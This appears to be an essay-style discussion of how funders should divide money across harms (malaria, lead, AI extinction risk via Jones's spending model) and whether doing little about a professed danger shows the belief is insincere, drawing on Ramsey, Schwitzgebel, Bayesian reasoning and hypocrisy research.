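In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), Emily Oehlsen, a managing director at Open Philanthropy, compares spending on malaria with spending on cancer. She reports that malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in high-income countries. A season of preventive malaria medicine costs about $5 to $6.50 per child. She would fund malaria treatment first, until another dollar spent on it saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer treatment. The funder might eventually pay for both, but the malaria programme would probably be much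 larger.

Actual giving does not follow this pattern. The table uses figures that Oehlsen reproduces for worldwide deaths and for spending by philanthropists and aid agencies. The last column is calculated from them by division.

| Cause | Deaths a year | Philanthropic and aid spending a year | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.9 million | about $10 billion | about $11,000 |
| Malaria | 0.6 million | about $2.5 billion | about $4,200 |
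| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | about $2 billion | about $1,700 |
| Lead exposure | 0.9 million | $10–15 million | $11–17 |
| Alcohol | 2.4 million | $5–10 million | $2–4 |

If returns were logarithmic and every cause were equally tractable, the best division would give every row the same figure in the last column. The actual figures differ by a factor of several thousand. This doesn't prove that donors give too much to HIV/AIDS, since its treatments work well and governments can reduce drinking through taxes that cost donors nothing. Oehlsen says we can't learn anything about tractability from ratios like these, and she finds it the hardest thing to judge about a new cause.

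A critic who finds very little spending on a large harm has good reason to ask whether anyone has looked for a remedy, even before she knows of one, because donors may have overlooked something cheap. In Bangladesh, for example, traders brightened turmeric with a pigment that was a major source of lead poisoning. Researchers tested spices in the markets, pressed suppliers to comply, and worked with a government that fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

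### When a large harm should get nothing

In the first table's formula, S divided by x^σ grows without limit as x approaches zero, so every harm gets at least a small share of the budget. This is unrealistic because the first dollar often achieves very little.

Suppose that the last of 101 units spent on the harm of 1 would still prevent 0.1% of it, or 0.001, while the first unit spent on the harm of 100 would prevent only 0.0005% of it, or 0.0005. The funder should then spend the whole budget on the smaller harm, and she can do so while believing that the larger harm is a hundred times worse. She should change the division if the budget grows enough to use up the good opportunities against the smaller harm, or if someone finds a better way to reduce the larger one.

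Sometimes the first units of effort achieve little and later ones achieve a lot. The economist Catherine Bobtcheff and her co-authors give the example of vaccination, where the benefit rises slowly at first, then steeply as a town approaches herd immunity, and then levels off. Suppose a health service has 60 doses, and two identical towns each need 60 to stop an outbreak. Giving 30 to each makes the marginal value equal in both towns but may stop neither outbreak. Giving all 60 to one town is better because it stops the outbreak there. Equalizing marginal value can therefore lead to a bad division when returns rise before they fall, so the funder has to compare whole plans instead.

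The council could face the same problem. If a repair costs $40 million and the council has $2 million, $2 million worth of concrete may not make the dam any safer. The council could reasonably spend nothing on concrete this year and put the money into a siren, or borrow enough for the full repair. It would be a mistake to spend the $2 million on a token repair because the dam is the biggest danger in town.

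Low tractability is a weaker reason to neglect research than to neglect treatment. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year and no treatment works. One unit of research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a cheap treatment that would save 10 of the 100 every year for 20 years. The expected benefit is 200 lives divided by 1,000, or 0.2 lives, whereas a unit spent on treating patients today would save nobody. The same research into a disease that killed one person a year would save an expected 0.002 lives. A very large harm that deserves no money for treatment may still deserve some for research.

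The result depends on the 1 in 1,000 figure, which is a guess in most real cases. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns implies that the first units of research into a neglected problem are the most valuable and that each further unit is worth less. Berger and Favaloro's example of a second $10 million for malaria research shows how fast the value could fall. For natural embryo loss, this reasoning supports some research but not a wholesale shift of money.

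### What a small donor should do

So far the funder has controlled all the money spent on each harm. Most people accused of inconsistency control very little of that money, and others have usually spent some already. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that other people spend 1,000 units on a harm of 100 and 5 units on a harm of 1. Another unit is worth about 100/1,000, or 0.1, against the larger harm and about 1/5, or 0.2, against the smaller. A donor with one unit to give therefore does about twice as much good by spending it against the smaller harm.

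She should also use the whole unit against that harm. The economist Steven Landsburg made a well-known case for this in 1997, which *Philanthropic diversification* summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the donor's first dollar does the most good at a particular charity, so does her second, and so on until she has nothing left to give. *The one charity theorem* gives the mathematics. A small gift hardly changes any charity's marginal value, so the total good done is approximately the sum of each gift multiplied by the marginal value at the charity that receives it. The donor maximises that sum by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal value.

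This reasoning doesn't apply to a donor who gives enough to change the marginal values. In the example, 5 more units would double spending on the smaller harm and lower the marginal value of that spending to 0.1, the same as for the larger harm. A donor with 106 units should therefore give 5 to the smaller harm and divide the remaining 101 in the ratio 100 to 1. Total spending would then be 1,100 units on the larger harm and 11 on the smaller, in exact proportion to their sizes. The principle that leads a small donor to support a single cause therefore leads a large one towards proportional spending.

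Being unsure which charity is best doesn't by itself change the advice for someone who wants to do as much expected good as possible, since she can give everything to her best guess. She might prefer to split her money to be more confident of having helped somebody. That preference is understandable, but it is at least partly a concern about her own record, and it may mean that fewer people get help.

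The blogger Felix Salmon raises a more practical objection to Landsburg. He argues in *On giving to charity* that people don't have a fixed sum to give away. Someone who sponsors a friend's charity run may be using money she would otherwise have spent at a restaurant, so the malaria charity she usually supports loses nothing. Similarly, a volunteer who joins a campaign against abortion because friends invited her might not have spent those evenings on any other cause. A critic who wants her to switch causes has to show that she would put the same effort into the new one.

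The best general defence of focusing on one harm is that small donors should concentrate their giving. This defence doesn't require the smaller harm to be worse in kind, and it fits the comparison with doctors who specialize. But having little to give only justifies choosing a single cause, and doesn't show which one to choose. In the example, the donor should give to the smaller harm because other people already spend 200 times as much on the larger one. If they spent only 100 units on the larger harm, another unit there would be worth 1, and the donor should give everything to it.

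Critics complain that hardly anyone tries to prevent natural embryo loss. If they are right, this neglect is a reason to work on it, and opponents of abortion who want to use this defence have to rely on the claim that most of the deaths aren't preventable.

A whole movement can't use the defence as easily as one member can. Suppose 20 donors with 5 units each all look at the original figures and give to fight the smaller harm. Spending against it rises from 5 to 105 units, and the marginal value of that spending falls to about 0.01, a tenth of the marginal value of spending against the larger harm. Each donor's reasoning would have been correct if she had been the only one. So a campaigner can justify spending all her time on abortion more easily than a large organisation can justify spending all its money on it. Both have to keep track of what similar people are doing.

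### How much to spend altogether

A council can divide its safety budget perfectly and still have a budget that is far too small. To set the total, it has to compare safety with everything else it could buy, and stop adding to the safety budget when another dollar of safety is worth no more than a dollar of something else.

The total may then be much smaller than the expected harm. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on computer security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to organisations that use AI systems to take actions, and explains that the last bits of vulnerability are the most expensive to remove. The limit doesn't hold in every case, since a single repair that removes a whole risk for half of the expected loss is worth buying.

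Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to estimate the right total for the risk that AI kills everyone. The model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats society as one person who divides an income between consumption and safety. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in his main case. Spending on safety means consuming less until then, but it raises the chance of living on afterwards. At the best level of spending, the last dollar of lost consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. This gives a short formula, in which s is the share of income spent on safety:

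s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so Jones puts this at 180. He then chooses what he considers low values for the other two terms, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. At that effectiveness, 1% more spending would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

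In Jones's full model, the effectiveness of spending can change as spending increases. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if society does nothing, and spending can remove at most half of that. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that spending a total of one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if society can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about future generations equal in number to everyone alive today.

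Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending was very ineffective. If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective, the best level falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. So a society could believe in a real risk of extinction and still be right to spend nothing on it, because even the first dollar would achieve too little.

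Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost almost 4% of GDP while limiting the spread of a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI higher than that. He admits that the analogy has many limitations, and that nobody has shown that losing 4% of GDP was the right response to Covid. The comparison shows only that people have accepted losses on this scale before.

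### The same formula with a higher risk

A 1% risk is lower than many people in the field estimate. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and some leaders of AI companies have given higher figures. The table shows the results of his short formula for risks of 10% and 25%, first with the same effectiveness and then with a tenth of it. These results are calculated from Jones's formula and are not his own.

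| Risk | Share of income, effectiveness 0.01 | Share of income, effectiveness 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 31% | 4.3% |

A tenfold cut in effectiveness cancels a tenfold increase in risk. This makes the formula hard to use, because effectiveness is the input with the least evidence behind it. Jones calls 0.01 plausible but doesn't derive it from any safety research. Two people who agree on a 10% risk could therefore recommend spending 15% and 1.8% of income because they disagree about how effective safety research is.

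Jones's figures also seem to treat time inconsistently. He values a life at a single sum worth 180 years of consumption, but society pays for safety every year until the danger arrives. Including ten years of costs in the formula instead of one reduces the result by a factor of about ten, which again gives the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

The full model appears to have the same problem when its results are converted to dollars. The baseline programme would spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which comes to about $134,000 for each American, since GDP per person is around $85,000. It would reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so by this arithmetic the programme costs about four times what it is worth.

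Counting all ten years of costs in Jones's equations raises the risk needed to justify a given level of spending. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%, whereas Jones got that figure at a risk of 1%. It is 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and zero at a risk of 1% with his other baseline values. His average of 8.1% across the simulations would also fall sharply. The case for very large spending therefore still holds for someone who shares the surveyed researchers' median estimates and thinks that safety spending is about as effective as Jones assumes. It is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only people alive today.

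The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates of it, which they put at about 1%. But their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no safety programme can do. Their 10% is better understood as the most society should pay for complete safety than as a budget for research that might fail.

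A belief in extreme danger can also reduce the reason to act. A later paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), finds that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. The paper offers this as an explanation of why humanity neglects catastrophic risks. Someone might think, for example, that there is a 50% chance that a nuclear war will kill everyone within the decade whatever happens with AI. Preventing an AI catastrophe is then worth about half as much to her as it would be otherwise, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to benefit. This is a poor reason for her to do less overall if she could also help to prevent the war.

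### Society's best choice and a company's

All these figures describe what would be best for society as a whole. Jones's model has one decision-maker, who pays the whole cost of safety and gets the whole benefit. An AI company pays for its own safety research, but nearly everyone the research protects is outside the company. Jones describes the externalities of AI companies' actions (their effects on outsiders) as huge. He suggests that governments could tax the chips used to train AI systems and spend the money on safety research.

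In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company may reason that slowing down alone would change little, and that it ought to stay in the race because it is safer than its rivals.

The percentages therefore can't be transferred from a country to a company. According to Gilson, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, so 15% would be over $4.6 trillion, which no company could pay. A company that believes in a 10% risk also can't conclude that it should spend 15% of its own budget on safety, because the formula doesn't include a company's revenue, rivals or customers. Company leaders who accept the model's assumptions do have a reason to support public spending on this scale, or a tax that pays for it.

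### Tiny chances of vast harms

Expected-value reasoning gives strange results when probabilities are extremely small and stakes are enormous. Suppose a funder can either save a million people for certain or pay for a project with a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^20 people, most of whom would live in the distant future. The project's expected value is 100 million lives, a hundred times that of the certain option, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that one should always choose such a project if the possible gain is large enough.

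Most people want to reject fanaticism, but it is hard to do so without giving up something else that seems right. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, 2024) describes this problem. Someone who can save a million lives for certain is offered a 99% chance of saving ten times as many instead. That looks like a good trade. The next trade again cuts the chance by a hundredth and multiplies the number of lives by ten, and it looks just as good. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who would rather save the original million for certain must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

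Some philosophers accept the gamble because they find the alternatives worse. This implies that anyone who describes a large enough disaster could claim all their money, however unlikely the story. Others hold that the value of saving more lives has an upper limit, so no number of lives can make up for a tiny chance of saving them. This avoids the gamble, but it means that once the numbers are very large, saving ten times as many people is hardly any better.

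Small risks add up, which is a problem for the simpler reply of ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. If a factory exposes a town to 10,000 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of destroying the town, every hazard falls below the threshold, but together they amount to a risk of about 0.5%.

In practice, the most useful reply is that people can seldom tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, so an expected value that depends on the difference is little better than a guess. Claims about larger stakes may also deserve less credence, since people can easily make up large numbers. This reply doesn't solve the paradox, because a tiny probability could be well established, but it gives a good reason to distrust most actual arguments that rely on tiny probabilities.

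None of this is a reason to dismiss a 1% risk. People routinely insure their houses against less likely events. Jones's model doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since it includes only people already alive and gives an answer of zero when the risk falls to 0.1%. The problem becomes serious for arguments that add trillions of future people to the calculation, or that multiply a very small chance that insects suffer by the number of insects in the world.

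## Whether inaction shows that the belief is not held

Critics also conclude from how little people do that those people don't hold the belief they state. Ord reasoned this way when he remarked on the silence over natural embryo loss, and the resident below the dam might reason the same way from the council's budget.

### Belief as readiness to act

The inference from inaction to lack of belief is most convincing if believing something just means being ready to act on it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey took roughly this view in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where he measured the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the feeling of conviction as a measure because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

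Ramsey imagines a traveller at a crossroads who takes the road he thinks is right, and then sees someone across the fields who could direct him. Let p be his credence that he is on the right road, G the amount he gains by arriving at the right place and not the wrong one, and f the cost of walking over to ask. Asking helps only if he is on the wrong road, so it is worth (1 − p) × G to him. If f is the most he would put up with, then

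p = 1 − f / G

Suppose reaching the right place is worth $100 more to him than reaching the wrong one. If he would put up with at most $20 worth of walking to check his route, his credence that he is going the right way is 0.8. If he would put up with only $1 worth, it is 0.99, whatever he says about being lost.

Doing nothing about a very large harm casts serious doubt on a person's claim to believe in it. The person may not hold the belief, or may not care much about the harm. Similarly, a traveller who says he has no idea whether he is on the right road, but won't cross the street to ask, is either surer than he admits or doesn't much care where he ends up.

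Other philosophers tie belief to a broader range of behaviour. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. He tells people so, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. On this view, someone who only says that the ice is thin lacks most of what the belief consists of.

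Even on this view, a believer may have an excuse for a particular failure to act. Ryle's skater might not warn the others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Schwitzgebel accepts such excuses but says they must have limits, since otherwise an observer could ascribe any belief to anyone. The council has a good excuse if the builders can't start until spring, but "we never act on engineers' reports" is a poor one, because a belief that affects nothing the council does is hardly worth ascribing to it.

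### Sincere people who don't act on what they say

Schwitzgebel describes three people whose conduct conflicts with what they sincerely say. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet a good essay from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student, and her bias affects her grading. Kaipeng, a Stoic, judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives to it the next morning and again the day after.

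Philosophers disagree about what these people believe. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think that Juliet believes what she concludes on reflection, and Gendler calls her automatic reactions "aliefs" to distinguish them from beliefs. David Hunter thinks she believes what her conduct expresses, even though she rejects it. Brie Gertler seems to think that such a person holds both beliefs at once. Rowbottom argues in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that people's confidence changes with their surroundings, so Kaipeng could be sure of his view of death while in his study and lose that confidence under fire.

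Schwitzgebel rejects all four answers. He thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal, much as a man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A simple answer may be good enough for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes the races are equal, while a black student choosing courses should hear that she doesn't. A journalist can report that the council believes the dam is dangerous, but a family deciding whether to live below it might need a different answer.

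In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel recommends a definition of belief that requires action, partly because it encourages people to examine how they live. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also opposes theories that put speech before action. These arguments about how to use the word "belief" don't help an observer discover why the councillors spent so little, which matters more to the people below the dam than how the word is defined.

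A budget, unlike these examples, is deliberate. Ben drove to the bridge out of habit, and Juliet's surprise is automatic, but councillors take months to set spending, and they debate it and vote on it. A considered refusal is therefore better evidence against a belief than a lapse is. However, the councillors also had time to consider what the money would achieve and what else they needed it for, so they could have had more reasons to refuse.

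People can also fail to do what they have decided is best, which philosophers call weakness of will. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone does this knowingly. If he were right, conduct would be a much better guide to belief than it seems to be. A woman may be convinced that she should have a lump examined, yet put off the appointment for months because she is afraid it is cancer. It would be a mistake to infer from her delay that she doesn't believe the lump may be cancer, because that belief is what causes the delay.

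A weak-willed person usually regrets her inaction and welcomes help, so the woman might be grateful if her sister made the appointment. Cohen's standing order is a useful test of weak will because it takes one signature and no further willpower. If someone blames her weak will for not giving and then refuses to sign, her failure to give needs another explanation.

Psychologists have not settled when beliefs lead to action. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier theories failed to explain when a particular belief influences behaviour, although journalists and other observers often assume that beliefs mainly drive it.

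Another possibility is that people who sincerely profess something have an attitude towards it other than ordinary belief. Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that much of what people call religious belief is an attitude of this kind, which he calls religious credence. According to Van Leeuwen, factual beliefs operate in every practical setting, govern a person's other attitudes, and give way to evidence. Religious credences lack these properties, and people elaborate on them freely, defer to special authorities about them, and feel that they ought to hold them.

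Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, replies that many beliefs about ordinary facts also don't guide behaviour outside certain settings, and that religious beliefs often do guide behaviour. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *Two paradigms for religious representation*, answers that Levy has misrepresented what he means by factual belief. Nobody knows how common the attitude is. The reviewer of Van Leeuwen's later book *Religion as Make-Believe* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the book contains no systematic evidence on how many religious people have this attitude.

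Van Leeuwen's distinction is still useful for the dam because it suggests looking at where the councillors use their figure. If they quote 10% at public meetings but ignore it when they plan a new school in the valley, they may regard it as what a responsible councillor says. A new inspection report would also be a test, because people who hold the figure as a factual belief should revise it when the evidence changes.

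### What a refusal can reveal

Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices, rather than their words, suggest they want. Critics extend the idea to beliefs when they say a small budget reveals what the council really thinks. Ramsey's formula shows that inferring a belief from a choice requires assumptions about the person's values and other beliefs. The traveller's limit of $20 implies a credence of 0.8 only if the right place is worth $100 more to him and he expects the stranger to know the way. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger can help, asking is worth half as much, and the same limit implies a credence of 0.6.

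The same thing happens with public spending. Suppose three councils each reject a $10 million scheme to protect those living below a dam that would kill 5,000 people if it failed.

| | Credence that the dam will fail | Share of deaths the scheme would prevent | Value placed on saving a life | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council A | 10% | 0.2% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Council B | 0.04% | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
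| Council C | 10% | 50% | $20,000 | $5 million |

Each council multiplies the 5,000 deaths by the three figures in its row and finds that the scheme is worth half its cost. Council A believes the dam is dangerous but doubts that the scheme would work. Council C believes the dam is dangerous and that the scheme would work, but places very little value on the lives of the people in the valley. Only Council B doubts the danger, and an observer who knows only that all three refused can't tell which council that is.

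The observer can better judge whether the belief is held by finding out the other two figures. A council that has spent $4 million on a junction to prevent one expected death is not Council C, and if it has also accepted its engineers' forecast that the scheme would halve the deaths, it is not Council A either. Refusing the scheme would then make sense only if the councillors' credence in a failure were below 0.1%, so a refusal would be strong evidence that they don't believe their own announcement.

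Ramsey proposed a way to separate beliefs from values. He starts with a proposition that a person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A for heads and B for tails or the other way round, her credence in heads must be ½. Ramsey can then use the coin to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other beliefs.

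Critics can rarely arrange such choices for the people they criticise. Even a bet on the dam would be a poor test of a councillor who lives below it, because if it failed she might not live to spend her winnings. The method also assumes that people consistently maximise expected utility, which weak-willed people don't do. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to the essay, Ramsey stopped treating these probabilities as psychological facts and read them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

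### Which omissions are informative

Inaction can still be evidence that a belief is not sincere. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how common inaction is among insincere people compared with sincere people. Suppose an observer gives even odds that someone who professes a belief in a great harm is sincere. She thinks that 60% of sincere people and 95% of insincere people would spend little on preventing it. Of 100 sincere and 100 insincere people, 60 and 95 respectively would then spend little. If she learns that someone spends little, the chance that the person is sincere falls from 50% to 60 / (60 + 95), or about 39%.

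Suppose somebody offers these people an easy step that they agree would work, and that 10% of the sincere and 80% of the insincere would refuse it. The chance that someone who refuses is sincere is 10 / (10 + 80), or about 11%. The table's percentages for sincere and insincere people are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| What the person does | Sincere people who would do it | Insincere people who would do it | Chance that the person is sincere |
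|---|---|---|---|
| Spends little | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Spends a lot | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Refuses a cheap, effective step | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Takes a cheap, effective step | 90% | 20% | 82% |

Low spending against a harm is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in it, because many sincere believers also spend little. They may know of no good remedy, have no money, or think that others are better placed to help. Refusing a cheap remedy is much stronger evidence because those explanations don't apply. A resident who doubts the councillors' sincerity would therefore learn more from whether they accept a cheap siren than from their budget.

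The observer's starting odds also matter. An observer who is 90% sure that someone is sincere should still be 85% sure after learning that she spends little, and about 53% sure after she refuses the easy step. Observers who start with different odds can therefore disagree about whether she is sincere, even if they agree on how strongly an omission counts as evidence.

An easy step is less informative about sincerity when everyone can see who takes it, because insincere people will take it to look sincere. If only 30% of them would refuse in public, a refusal leaves the chance that someone is sincere at 25%, rather than 11%. Agreeing is also weaker evidence of sincerity, since 70% of insincere people would agree too.

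An observer who learns both facts should lower the chance of sincerity to about 7% only if each fact is independent evidence. For example, a sincere councillor who distrusts the siren's manufacturer may, for the same reason, distrust every other remedy and spend little.

Real percentages would have to come from people whose sincerity is clear on other grounds. Hershenov's proposed poll of abortion opponents who know they have lost a child before birth would be a start. If most of those who named and mourned that child gave nothing to miscarriage research, low giving would be weak evidence that anyone else is insincere.

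The calculation also treats sincerity as a matter of yes or no, which Schwitzgebel would dispute. Someone like Juliet doesn't belong in either column.

### Birds, carbon footprints and hypocrites

Research on how people respond to large numbers gives one reason to expect many sincere people to spend little. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, economists argued about whether surveys could put a price on environmental damage. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested such surveys by asking people in shopping malls how much they would pay to protect migratory waterfowl. One group read about saving 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and a third about 200,000.

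The three groups gave essentially the same answer. The researchers had expected people to pay more to save more birds, though not exactly 100 times as much for 100 times as many. A companion survey had a similar result when it compared a programme to reduce the effects of small oil spills with one that covered all spills.

The researchers kept 855 of the 1,205 responses to the bird survey. They removed 206 answers that weren't numbers, 95 from people who put down zero as a protest, and 49 that were implausibly large or unusual. Exxon paid for the research and stood to gain if the surveys proved unreliable. In the second edition, Desvousges writes that he had expected the survey to pass the test and was surprised by the result. His co-author Kevin Boyle writes that Exxon put no pressure on the team, although the book's preface thanks Exxon staff for their guidance.

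The study was influential, and in 1993 a panel of experts advising the US government decided that surveys of this kind should have to show that people's answers change with the amount of damage. Economists have argued about the result ever since, and defenders of the surveys say careful design can solve many of the problems. Boyle points out that each person saw only one number. Shoppers can usually compare options, and when surveys show people several levels of damage, their answers have sometimes varied more with the amount.

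The experiment didn't measure what people believed about the birds, but it gives no reason to think the third group doubted the figure of 200,000. People can apparently accept a large number without letting it affect what they offer to pay. If that is common, a modest donation to prevent an enormous harm is poor evidence that the donor doubts the harm's size, though it doesn't follow that the donation is the right size. No individual gave inconsistent answers, since the pattern appears only when the groups are compared.

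The payments were also hypothetical. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what others paid in parallel cash transactions, and the typical overstatement was 35%. People routinely overstate what they would pay, even for things nobody doubts they believe in.

According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what* (2016), a second set of experiments, conducted as two large online surveys, found that Americans are more likely to follow advice on saving energy from climate scientists with small carbon footprints than from those with larger ones.

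Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated part of this work with 3,646 Americans. Each participant read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended using less energy and supported one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone in the audience then asked how much energy he used at home. In one version he had a modest house and a low energy bill, and in the other a large house and a high bill.

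The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second, on a scale from −1 to +1. Support for his policy fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, except for renewable energy, where the drop was too small to be reliable.

Part of the fall in credibility comes from how credibility was measured. One of the six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and another asked whether he was sincere. A participant who moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on the consistency question alone would lower the score by 0.33, while the average difference was 0.44. Few participants probably moved that far, but some of the difference must reflect participants noticing what was in the story. The smaller effect on policy support doesn't have this problem.

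In another experiment, with 1,772 participants, a researcher who had cut back on flying or home energy was about as credible as one with a small carbon footprint. Participants seemed to judge him by his current behavior and largely forgave his past.

In earlier surveys, according to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, audiences reacted more strongly to a researcher's energy use at home than to his flying, even though flying usually adds much more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying because the job seems to require it. If so, the reaction makes sense as a judgement of the researcher's sincerity rather than of the damage he did, because a sincere researcher may have to fly to conferences but doesn't have to live in a large, badly equipped house.

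These experiments are good evidence about audiences, but the climate researchers in every version were fictional, so the results don't show whether scientists with large footprints are any less convinced of the danger. The participants were also more liberal than Americans in general, and they reported only what they intended to do.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue that someone who condemns a kind of behaviour implies that she doesn't engage in it, and that people resent her when this turns out to be false. They tested this in five studies. Condemning bad behaviour made a person seem good more effectively than directly claiming to behave well. When the person turned out to do what she condemned, participants judged her more harshly than someone who had directly lied about her own conduct.

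The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of the studies, in which 619 people each read four scenarios. Participants did not negatively judge "honest" hypocrites, who condemn something but admit that they do it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help, so candour in general did not earn forgiveness. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people saw honest hypocrites as no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet.

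Jordan's studies measured how much people blame hypocrites, not whether they think hypocrites believe what they say. The result suggests that people can tolerate a gap between someone's values and conduct as long as she doesn't hide it. A council that announced the danger and admitted it was spending far too little on it might escape most of the resentment, though the admission wouldn't make the people below the dam any safer. But not every kind of candour helps. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes later research in which people who admitted to a nuanced moral position suffered more for it than hypocrites did.

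### What an organisation believes

The councillors may not all believe the same thing, and an organisation's leaders and staff often disagree with each other and with its official documents. A critic who says that an organisation doesn't believe its own warning therefore has to explain what it means for an organisation to believe something.

Margaret Gilbert argues in *On Social Facts* (1989) that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, rather than when most of them believe it individually. She describes a poetry discussion group that settles on an interpretation which individual members may privately doubt. Anyone who later contradicts it without explanation can expect a rebuke from the others. Similarly, councillors who have agreed on the 10% figure have to stand by it in public, whatever each of them thinks.

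Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), discuss a problem with forming group judgements by voting. Suppose three councillors agree that they should pay to repair a dam if and only if the dam is dangerous and the repair would work.

| | Is the dam dangerous? | Would the repair work? | Should the council pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | No |
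| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The council will announce that the dam is dangerous and that the repair would work, and then refuse to pay for it. Every councillor voted honestly, though a resident might conclude that they were lying. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of members' views if it treats all members alike and all questions alike.

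A group can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the answer that follows from them, in which case this council would pay. It could also vote only on the payment and publish no view about the dam. An organisation that wants its beliefs to guide its actions therefore has to choose its procedures for that purpose, because the sincerity of its members is not enough.

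Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects that accounts like Gilbert's can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. Suppose all the councillors privately put the risk at 1% but agree to adopt 10% as the council's position because a higher figure will attract a government grant. They are jointly committed to the 10% figure, so on Gilbert's account the council seems to believe it. Lackey would say the council is lying. On her account, a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) believe it themselves. Their grounds for believing it must also fit together reasonably well.

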